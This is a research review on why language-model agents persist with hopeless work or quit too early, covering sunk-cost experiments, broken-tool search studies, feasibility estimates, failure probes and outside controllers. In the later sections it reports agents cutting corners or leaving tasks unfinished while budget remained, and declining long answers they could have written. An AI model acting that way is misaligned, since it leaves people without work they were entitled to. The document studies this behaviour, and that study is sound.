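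Nahum and colleagues paired tasks at random, so their experiment is not a demand-selection test like Kool and colleagues' card decks. The two tasks in a pair could differ in subject, usefulness, legality and whether a language model could do them at all. The researchers also stopped each run once the model had chosen, so choosing the easier task never saved it any work. The model may still have chosen as if the work would follow, because it had instructions to do the task it picked.

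One result is some evidence against an effort cost. The models' ratings of how challenging, interesting and valuable a task was tended to rise together, and higher scores on the factor combining these ratings were associated with higher motivation.

Resemblance to people is also weak evidence by itself that an agent has human costs. The token counts that Hu and Wang studied track human response times, but that doesn't show any cost to the model.

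### Past spending as a test

Sunk cost is a sharper test because, under the other views, past token use has no effect of its own. Two agents might have the same work left, the same chance of success and the same remaining budget, though one has already used ten times as many tokens. The shadow price of the next token is the same for both, and so is a constant training penalty. If the agent that has used more tokens is more reluctant to stop, it may have learned this from people.

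*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may acquire reasoning shortcuts from human text. But its benchmark combines sunk cost with three other biases in one score, so the score does not show how much sunk cost contributes.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested sunk cost directly in OpenAI's o4-mini. It adapted a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which people invested most in a failing course of action when they had chosen it themselves. In the adapted version, a financial executive puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, after good or bad results, the company has another $20 million to divide between the two divisions.

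| Role of the model | Results of the first investment | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who made the first choice | Bad | Gave the same division $4.65 million |
| New investor who inherited the choice | Bad | Gave it $5.18 million |
| Investor who made the first choice | Good | Gave it $14.41 million |
| New investor who inherited the choice | Good | Gave it $14.19 million |
| Adviser to an executive who wants to reinvest | Bad | Supported the plan in 0% of runs |
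| Adviser to an executive who wants to switch | Bad | Supported the plan in 12.6% of runs |
| Adviser to an executive who wants to reinvest | Good | Supported the plan in 5.6% of runs |
| Adviser to an executive who wants to switch | Good | Supported the plan in 85.8% of runs |

As an investor, o4-mini moved money out of failing divisions. It gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one it had not, whereas people give more. The prompt for that condition also warned the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may explain the small difference. Its answers as an adviser are harder to interpret, because it never supported reinvesting in a failing division but seldom supported leaving one either.

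Two further experiments did produce escalation. In the first, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division. They continued to favour it in 46.2% of runs when one copy had the final say, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. But the published averages are inconsistent. The paper reports that one division received an average of 46% of the money in the first group and 99% in the second, which implies about 73% overall, but it gives 49%. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

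In the other experiment, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This shows that o4-mini can play a character who keeps funding a declining division, but it is poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Stock options and a threatened job are future consequences, and they give the executive a reason to support the division regardless of past spending. Barkett and colleagues did not test an executive with the same options but no history of supporting the division.

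### Recognising the textbook case

A model's training text includes psychology textbooks as well as stories about stubborn people. A model that recognises a sunk-cost problem might imitate the people in the original experiment or give the answer the textbooks recommend. Either way, its answer would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside famous problems.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Some prompts used the textbook scenario and others an invented project with the same structure. Half of the prompts named the experiment, and the rest presented it as a routine task. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where everyone else in a group gives an obviously wrong answer, the same model went along with the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when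 it didn't.

Sunk cost produced no similar effect. Past investment made no difference in nine of twelve conditions and changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. So gpt-oss-120B does not imitate the human result even when the prompt encourages it to. But Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have made the right answer too obvious for a moderate influence to change.

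*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows that counting only a model's choices can miss such an influence. A decision model called Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses to Arkes and Blumer's original task and an edited version. But prior spending raised the average probability that Jev assigned to investing. It rose from 1.00% to between 5.9% and 7.1% in the original, depending on the order of the answers, and from zero to just over 9% in the edited version. A shift of that size might change some decisions if the project were more attractive.

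### Abandoning a goal in progress

Advising a company to drop a project also differs from dropping one's own work halfway through. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a fishing game that is closer to the second situation. The player tries to fill as many nets as possible, each with a single kind of animal. On every trial the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while taking a different one empties it first. These amounts change gradually and sometimes jump, so it is often best to give up a partly filled net.

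Molinaro and colleagues searched over possible future moves to calculate how much a player would gain by switching at each point. The *indifference point* is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is zero for a perfect player, positive for one who stays too long and negative for one who leaves too soon. They ran each model 40 times and compared the results with existing data from people.

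| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to calculate |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B overstayed about as much as people did. GPT-5 stayed even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first choice once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. Centaur switched too often.

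Centaur's early switching is some evidence against the inheritance view. Its developers fine-tuned it on the results of psychology experiments, so if models get their persistence from data about people, Centaur should be one of the most human-like players. However, it often failed to give a valid answer and had to try again, so the early switching may reflect general unreliability.

The two close matches are also weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people and chose worse alternatives when it switched, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute its persistence to generally poor play. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures, but the human data were public and may have been in its training text, in which case it inherited the results of one experiment rather than a general human reluctance to quit.

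Players can stay too long in this game for reasons other than sunk cost. A half-full net has value because it needs fewer animals to finish, and a player who overestimates that value will stay too long even if past effort doesn't affect the decision. A model may also stay because it tends to repeat its last choice. In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, a game about brewing potions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous trial 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7% of trials. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and got the recipe right on 40% of trials.

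Molinaro and colleagues also told three models to act as the university students who had played the potion game, but this made little difference to how closely the models resembled people. That is evidence against the idea that an agent's persistence depends mainly on the character it plays, at least if a prompt is enough to change the character.

### Dead ends in an agent's history

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied the question in agents that search for information. They built 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question that takes four documents to answer. One question is which organisation the curator of an invented event founded. The route to the answer goes through a delegation to the curator's biography, while another route, through the organising committee, does not lead to the answer.

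Some agents started with a fabricated record of ten searches along the dead-end route. Others started with a record that had the same structure and nearly the same length, but whose ten searches were for unrelated documents. The rest started with no record. Every agent could then make 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched routes if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

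With no record, all nine models switched every time. After the unrelated searches, eight still did, while Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs. The dead-end record reduced switching further, by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models, and not at all in MiniMax M2.5. The effect persists in newer and more capable models, at 15 points in Claude Opus 5 and 5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. A history of failure can therefore keep an agent on a bad route, and the length of the text doesn't explain the effect.

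People persist more with a failing choice when they are responsible for it, so an agent that inherited this behaviour should be more reluctant to abandon its own work. Xiao and Yu tested this by describing the same earlier searches either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by dead ends, switched 8 points less when the searches were described as someone else's, which is the opposite of the predicted direction, but the difference was not statistically reliable. This looks more like an effect of the text in the context than inherited human commitment.

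In an exploratory version, the agents did the early work themselves, and the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Many agents then answered without searching again. Of those that searched again, 49% to 99% switched, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 nearly always searched again, and it switched in 85% of those runs. These figures have no matched comparison, so they can't show whether doing the work made the agents more reluctant to switch.

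The main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spending either. Unlike the unrelated record, the dead-end record contained information about people and organisations that seemed relevant to the question. After either record, the prompt included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off, which meant staying on the dead-end route if the agent was already on it.

### Varying only what was spent

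Past effort is often evidence about the chance of success. Suppose an agent knows that a bug is in one of 100 equally likely files. The first file has a 1% chance of containing it, but after 60 fruitless checks the next file has a 2.5% chance, so the agent is right to become more willing to continue. If the task may be impossible, the same history is a reason to stop. An experiment on sunk cost therefore has to keep the evidence about success fixed.

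One way to test this view is to set the price of the work after the agent has done it. Suppose an agent makes three attempts to repair a program with each of two methods, and the experimenter arranges for both to produce equally promising results. The harness then flips a coin to decide which method's work is charged at 50 credits and which at 5. The experimenter tells the agent that the charges were random and came from an account it can't use again. Further attempts cost the same under both methods, and every agent has the same budget left.

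The two histories now contain the same evidence and differ only in which method cost more. An agent that considers only prospects and future costs should continue with each method equally often, whichever way the coin fell. An agent with a sunk-cost effect should favour the method that cost 50 credits.

To test quitting itself, the experimenter could offer a single method and a small fixed payment for stopping, and vary only the earlier charge. The payment should be close to the value of continuing, so that agents sometimes stop and sometimes continue. Otherwise the answers could again be unanimous, like Jev's. Where possible, the experimenter should also record the probability of each choice. In some runs, the experimenter should attribute the earlier attempts to another agent, because a human-like effect should be weaker in those runs.

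If agents persisted longer after a higher charge, neither their remaining budget nor a constant penalty on future work could explain it, and inheritance from human text would become the leading explanation. A null result would be evidence against an inherited sunk-cost effect, but not against the broader view that agents inherit human costs. People write about quitting too early, refusing to quit, and avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy. Almost any result would fit the view unless its supporters specify in advance which of these a model will reproduce.

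## Why agents continue when the work is going nowhere

*Fruitless persistence* means continuing an approach after the evidence shows that it is very unlikely to succeed. A long run of failures doesn't by itself show that continuing is a mistake. If searches have no cost, an agent that has run eight useless searches in a row does best to keep searching until its last permitted action, then use that action to give the likeliest answer. Whether persistence is a mistake depends on what continuing costs, what the agent believes about its chances, and whether that belief affects what it does.

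### When to give up on a source

Suppose an agent has to answer a question with a search tool that has a 50% chance of being dead. A dead tool never returns anything useful, while a live one returns something useful on half of all queries. The agent earns 1 point if it gets a useful result, which lets it answer correctly, and nothing otherwise. Each query deducts 0.05 points.

After *n* useless results in a row, the chance that the tool is alive is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The chance that the next query will help is half of that:

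$$p_n = \frac{1}{2(1 + 2^n)}$$

The first query has a 25% chance of earning the point. The chance falls to 16.7% after one useless result, 10% after two, 5.6% after three and 2.9% after four. Each query takes 0.05 points off the score, so it is worth making only while its chance is above 5%, and the agent should stop after four useless results. The agent only has to consider the next query, because the chance keeps falling and no later query will be worth making if the next one isn't.

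The stopping point also depends on how well the agent could do without the tool. If it could guess correctly from memory 40% of the time, a useful result would add only 0.6 points to its expected score, and it should stop after three useless results.

In *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, McGuire and Kable apply similar reasoning to people waiting for something that could arrive at any time. They argue that how long someone should wait depends on the distribution of possible delays. Someone waiting for a bus that comes every ten minutes should stay after nine minutes, because the bus must be close. But if the bus may have been cancelled, each minute without it makes cancellation more likely, and after half an hour the person should walk. Giving up can therefore be a correct inference from the time already spent waiting,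 rather than a failure of willpower.

People seem to make this inference with some practice. *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012) compared two conditions with similar reward rates, only one of which rewarded long waits. Participants adjusted how long they would wait as they gained experience. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* replicated the result and found that the difference between the conditions grew over time. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, people quit waiting sooner when the average reward rate was higher, as they should if waiting has an opportunity cost.

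The four views lead to different predictions about an agent whose search tool has stopped working. If only the operator pays for the calls, the agent should answer later when the deadline is later. If training penalized every call, rather than only going over budget, the agent should stop at the same point regardless of the deadline. A limited budget should make it stop early only if another tool draws on the same budget. Habits inherited from humans could make it stop earlier or later.

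### Agents with a broken search tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, designed an experiment that can distinguish some of these predictions. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. An agent had a total of eight actions, and with each one it could search a set of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its final answer.

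When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. In one version of the experiment, the tool failed every time. In others, it recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or never failed. An agent that always left at the first useless result would do badly when the tool recovered, and one that never left would waste actions when the tool kept failing.

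Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgments, beliefs and actions separately. After a result, they copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They discarded the reply, so asking couldn't change what the agent did next. For three of the models, they also asked copies to estimate the chance of success if the agent continued and if it answered at once.

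Every model whose judgments were recorded correctly called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognised a paragraph with the needed facts 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B recognised such paragraphs only 57% of the time.

The agents rarely stopped to answer, even after judging five results in a row useless. At that point, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. When the harness forced Haiku to answer then, it was right on 114 of the 284, although the tool had given it nothing useful. In one run where the harness did not force an answer, Haiku correctly recalled at the sixth step that a person in the question belonged to a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions.

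These numbers measure how much the agents lost by never answering, not by searching for too long. An agent that used seven actions to search and the eighth to guess might have got most of the same 114 questions right. The basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that a missing answer would count as wrong, and an agent that thinks it can search indefinitely without penalty has no reason to guess.

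Zhang and colleagues compared different histories at the same step to find out what stopping depends on. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One judged all five useless, while the other judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that adds up evidence against the tool should be more likely to stop in the first case. The *contrast* is the probability of answering after a history of only useless results, minus the probability after a history with an earlier useful result. It should be positive for an agent that stops on accumulated evidence, and zero for one that answers at a fixed step or at the deadline. Both histories contain the same number of calls, so a sunk-cost effect can't produce the difference.

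The original plan was to use a simpler measure, which compared the chance of answering after four or five failures with the chance after one or two. That measure would have been misleading, because a simulated agent that always answers at the sixth action scores +0.5 on it while ignoring the evidence.

For all four open models, the contrast was slightly negative. That could mean they answered because of earlier useful evidence, which would be reasonable. In a further analysis that separated the effects of useful evidence and useless results, each extra useless result lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so useless results did not push these agents towards stopping.

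### Permission, budgets, prices and rules

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the agents knew or could do, usually one change at a time.

| Condition | Contrast, three 7–8B models | Contrast, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget of eight actions, with a counter | −0.20 to −0.10 | 0.00 |
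| Budget plus a price of 0.05 per call | −0.19 to −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | Not tested |
| Instruction to answer after five useless results | −0.31 to +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Harness enforces the same rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | +0.33 |

Allowing the models to answer from memory hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

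Stating a budget had the effect that the no-cost explanation predicts. The prompt gave the limit, counted down the remaining actions and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the tool always failed, the smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many calls but got no more questions right. The extra calls waste the operator's money, but making them isn't a mistake for an agent that loses nothing with each call.

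Deducting points for each call is therefore the more revealing test. If each call loses 0.05 points and a correct answer earns 1, the agent in the worked example should stop after four useless results, regardless of the deadline. The smaller models kept answering at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. Qwen3-32B's contrast rose to +0.09, but most of this disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared only runs with the same pattern of failures.

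Claude Haiku 4.5's average success over the six versions of the tool rose from 52% to 66% on the same 200 questions when it was told the price. When the tool always failed, Haiku now answered almost every question, typically at the seventh action. But its chance of stopping at a given step didn't depend on how long the tool had been failing. The price also came with the budget and the warning about missing answers, and Haiku was never tested with the budget alone, so the price itself may have contributed nothing.

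In one condition, the harness wrote the agent's judgment and its running total of useless results into the conversation at every step, then asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering now. The smaller models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop, so losing count wasn't the problem either. A plain instruction to stop after five useless results didn't work reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku only partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of what they had judged.

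The agents could switch to a backup tool that searched an intact copy of the paragraphs, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after a single useless result. Qwen2.5-7B switched on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama got 5% of the questions right, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

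The two Qwen3 models seem to respond to having an alternative, as the opportunity-cost model would predict. Without the backup, Qwen3-32B nearly always stayed with the broken tool. But the prompt also suggested using the backup when the main search didn't help, so the models may simply have followed that suggestion. In another test, the prompt mentioned both answering and switching to the backup, and three of the four models chose the backup first at least 90% of the time. This suggests that these models also persist because they tend to avoid answering without evidence.

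Taking the decision to stop away from the agent did work. Once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search tools and left only the option to give a final answer. Averaged over all six versions of the tool, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. Doubling the budget barely changed the stopping point. The rule guarantees the positive contrast, so that result is not a discovery, but the gain in success shows that the agents' judgments were good enough to act on. A version of the rule that used randomly timed judgments did worse.

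For three of the models, the harness didn't need to ask for a judgment, because a simple keyword program could detect that judgment almost as well in the reasoning the agent had already written. However, enforcing the rule can lower success when continuing would have worked. When the tool recovered after five failures, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20% under the rule.

### Larger models and reasoning

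Most of these conditions ran on small open models that are now old, so the results may not apply to current agents. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model Zhang and colleagues tested, was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. Its contrast was +0.12 on a version of the measure based on when the tool failed. It answered on 69 of the 100 questions where the tool always failed. Even so, it used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success with the broken tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain over all six versions was about two points, which could be chance.

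Letting a model reason before acting changed when it stopped trying more than how it decided to stop. With a permanently broken tool, Qwen3-32B gave an answer on 97% of questions in reasoning mode, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the reasoning model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

Search-R1 is an agent trained with reinforcement learning to search. When its search tool was not working, it answered about half of the questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. At a given step, it was no more likely to stop when the tool had been failing for longer. This is weak evidence against the view that training sets effort cost, because Search-R1's training rewarded outcomes and may not have penalized searching.

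The basic result also replicated on 300 new questions, where the contrast was the preregistered main measure, and on a separate fact-checking task. When the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the answer, judgments were less accurate, and agents stopped somewhat more often after five of these results, on up to 23% of questions.

### Beliefs about finishing the task

Recognising a useless result is easier than recognising that a whole task is hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, could tell when a task was hopeless. The tasks were search questions, software repairs, a simulated warehouse and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push may be impossible to undo.

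Each agent first did the task without having to estimate anything. Lin and colleagues then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more of the budget it would need. It could give a range or declare the task impossible. For runs that succeeded, they scored a range as

$$S = \mathbf{1}[\,lo \le R \le hi\,]\cdot\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{hi - lo}{R}\right)$$

where *R* is the amount the agent really went on to use, and *lo* and *hi* are the ends of the range. If the agent needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A range of 1,100 to 1,300 scores zero because it misses, and a range 1,000 tokens wide scores zero because it's too vague.

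The models were poor at estimating, and being good at a task didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, at 72%, but its ranges contained the right figure only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58%, and its ranges contained it 44% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high.

More importantly for quitting, the models recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent with these beliefs would go on too long even if it weighed costs and benefits perfectly. In the worked example, if an agent still believed after four useless results that its next query had a 20% chance of helping, it would be right to make that query at a cost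 of 0.05.

The warnings still had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that having the harness stop each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. False alarms and token savings were both lowest for Claude Opus 4.7 and highest for GPT-5.2 Instant.

Whether to accept that trade depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 runs in 100 fail, and a stopping policy saves half of their tokens but loses three successes. The operator saves the cost of 20 failed runs, so the policy is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the cost of about seven failed runs. A software repair that someone badly needs may well be worth more.

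Training can improve these beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a Sokoban puzzle was still feasible, and training on examples raised this to about 90%. The ranges it estimated improved much less, and contained the right figure only 47% of the time even after further reinforcement learning. Other small models that learned to estimate on one task kept between 17% and 36% of their score when tested on another.

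### Signs of failure inside the model

When a model is asked whether it will succeed, its answer may not reflect everything the network has computed about its chances. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), Ruan, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of failure in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They ran three small models on a crafting game, TextCraft, and a simulated shop, WebShop. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the run will fail.

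In the crafting game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 86% of the time after a single round. In the shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started near chance, at 59%, and reached 90% by the third round. Predictions from visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth.

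Ruan and colleagues used the probes to abort runs. A run has to pass every check to continue to the end, so two checks that each pass 98% of good runs may together pass as few as 96%. The researchers therefore set the thresholds jointly, aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. This saved between 25% and 60% of all generated tokens, depending on the model and the task. Aiming to keep 95% reduced the savings to between 14% and 45%.

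The probes show that useful evidence about failure is available inside the network well before the agent's behaviour reveals it. They don't establish that the agent knows it will fail and carries on anyway. A classifier can extract information that the model never uses in choosing an action, and it may be detecting that a task is of a kind that is hard for the model. The warnings in *BAGEN* may come late because asking a model about its chances is a poor way to find out what its activations contain, although the models and tasks there are different.

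### Outside controllers

If the agent doesn't act on such signals, another model could act on them instead. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tried this with a command-line agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The controller was Jev, the decision model from the sunk-cost experiments, which picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. The harness consulted Jev after repeated failures, after repeated commands or outputs, every ten steps, and whenever the agent tried to finish. Jev could let the agent continue, abandon the run, or advise the agent to investigate, recover or verify its work.

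Vats compared the controller Jev with four alternatives: no controller, a set of fixed rules, a small language model (Claude Haiku 5.5), and a placebo that intervened at the same moments as Jev but chose its actions at random, in the proportions Jev had used earlier. Across 315 runs on 21 tasks, Jev raised the cost of an attempt by 19%, and the pass rate was 73% with or without it. The placebo did about as well as Jev and cost no more than having no controller.

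Jev's estimates of whether the work was complete were informative. Given one finish request from a run that passed and one from a run that failed, it rated the passing run higher 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the small language model. But its probabilities were far too low, averaging 50% when 87% of those runs passed. Acting on them therefore meant asking the agent to check work that was usually already correct.

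No controller abandoned a run in any of the 315 trials, although the placebo never had that option. All 15 runs of one task, *make-doom-for-mips*, continued until they hit the time limit or the spending cap, as did 10 of the 17 failures without a controller. Jev was much worse at spotting hopeless runs than at judging whether work was finished, since the probability it gave to abandoning barely distinguished failing runs from passing ones. The good judgment in the paper's title therefore concerns only whether work is done. The experiment can't show what a controller with a reliable signal of failure would achieve.

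### No cost, wrong beliefs or unused judgments

The lack of a cost is enough to explain much of this persistence. It explains why some agents search until a stated deadline before answering, and why they search twice as long when the deadline is moved later. When calls are free, long, hopeless runs are not evidence of irrationality.

It can't be the whole explanation for the small models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because they also ignored a stated price. Mistaken beliefs don't explain their behaviour either. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points in its runs, but it did so at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443 such points. Self-reported probabilities are unreliable, but the errors would have to be very large to explain gaps of this size. The best explanation is that these models' judgments about whether to continue don't affect their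 decisions.

For larger models on long tasks, wrong beliefs are the more likely cause. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly because of the evidence, so its judgment seems to have some influence on whether it continues. The capable models in *BAGEN* thought failing tasks were feasible until very late. An agent can judge each result correctly and still misjudge the task, because it has to combine those judgments, as the formula for *pₙ* does. It could combine them incorrectly even if it acts on its beliefs as it should.

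People in the waiting experiments managed both steps, but they had the advantage of facing the same distribution of delays many times, so they could learn how long to wait. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an agent started fresh on each question and couldn't learn how often a failing tool recovers.

A fairer test would tell a current frontier model how often tools fail and how often working ones help, charge it for each call and set no deadline. With the numbers in the worked example, it should stop after four useless results. If it continued, the experimenter could ask a copy of the model to estimate the chance that the next query would help. An estimate well above 5% would suggest that the agent continued because of a wrong belief, while one near 3% would suggest that it didn't act on its own judgment.

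## Why agents stop while more work would pay

*Giving up early* means stopping while resources remain and further work would probably have been worthwhile. An agent that stops with most of its budget left may be giving up early, or it may be right that more work would not help enough to justify using more of the budget. An agent that gives up early may have an effort cost, may falsely believe that it is running out of resources, or may have a habit from training of writing briefly or avoiding tools.

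Suppose an agent has a working draft of a program, worth 60% as much as the finished version. Finishing it takes another 30,000 tokens, and running out of tokens halfway would leave the program broken and worth nothing. The agent should continue if

$$qV - c > 0.6V, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.6 + \frac{c}{V}$$

Here *V* is the value of the finished program, *q* is the agent's estimate of the chance that it has enough tokens, and *c* is the effort cost of the extra work. With no effort cost, the agent should continue whenever *q* is above 60%. If it has 100,000 tokens left but believes it has 20,000, *q* is close to zero and it stops, which would be the right decision if the belief were true. If *q* is accurate at 75% but the effort cost is 0.2*V*, the threshold rises to 80% and the agent also stops. An agent that stops out of habit does so without comparing *q* with a threshold.

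### What a bigger budget should change

The four views of the agent's costs make different predictions about what happens when the operator raises the stated budget.

| View | Effect of a larger stated budget |
|---|---|
| Only the operator pays | The agent uses the extra tokens wherever they improve its chances |
| Training sets the cost | No effect if training charged a fixed amount per token; longer work if the penalty depended on the stated budget |
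| A limited budget creates opportunity cost | With several tasks, longer work on each, because the shadow price falls; with one task, the agent had no reason to stop early anyway |
| Agents inherit human costs | The agent slows down roughly as a person would on hearing that there is more time, though the view doesn't settle by how much |

All four predictions concern the budget the agent knows about. If the operator raises the limit without telling the agent, nothing in its context changes until it passes the old limit.

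### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its context limit

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, soon noticed that it rushed. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model summarised its work and made quicker decisions as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished although plenty of space remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and Cognition called it "very precise about these wrong estimates". Developers call this behaviour *context anxiety*, whether or not the model feels anything.

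Cognition stopped the rushing by turning on a test version of the model with a window of one million tokens and capping its use at 200,000. After 150,000 tokens, an agent has filled 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. With Cognition's cap, though, the agent with the larger window could also use only another 50,000 tokens. If a real shortage of space or a cost that grew with every token had caused the rushing, the capped agent should have rushed too. The larger window changed the model's estimate of how much space it had, probably because Anthropic tells Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window.

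The remedy works by giving the agent a different false belief, that it has far more space than the cap allows. The harness therefore has to summarise the history before the agent reaches the cap.

Anthropic had the same trouble when it used Sonnet 4.5 to build whole applications over several hours. Its harness could *compact* the history by summarising it to free space, but the agent still wrapped up early. Anthropic then used *context resets*, which start a fresh agent with an empty context and a note on the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem but used more tokens and added delay and complexity. Compaction's failure is further evidence that the amount of free space did not matter. Perhaps something in the summarised history made the agent keep believing it was short of space, though Anthropic did not test this.

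When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped the resets and ran the agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Its engineers wrote that the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight".

So the cost, if there was one, is not built into language-model agents. Opus 4.5 also has a finite window, produces one token at a time, and has an operator who pays for each token. The rushing must have come from something specific to Sonnet 4.5, most likely its training. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic may have corrected the model's estimates of its remaining space or changed what the model does when space is short. The disappearance of the rushing is hard to explain on the inheritance view, because both models presumably learned from much the same human writing. A supporter would have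 to say that later training suppressed the human pattern in Opus 4.5 but not in Sonnet 4.5.

### Answers that seem too long to write

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to look for similar behaviour in six models. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Another language model searched the models' reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write.

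Claude Sonnet 3.7 abandoned the puzzle with such a statement in 73% of its failures, DeepSeek R1 in 66%, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 11%. Declining to write a long answer therefore seems to be a different behaviour from rushing at the end of a long session.

Some of these refusals were correct. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. The estimate must be rough, because Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles. A ten-disk solution takes only about 26,000 tokens, so a model that refuses to write one is giving up early.

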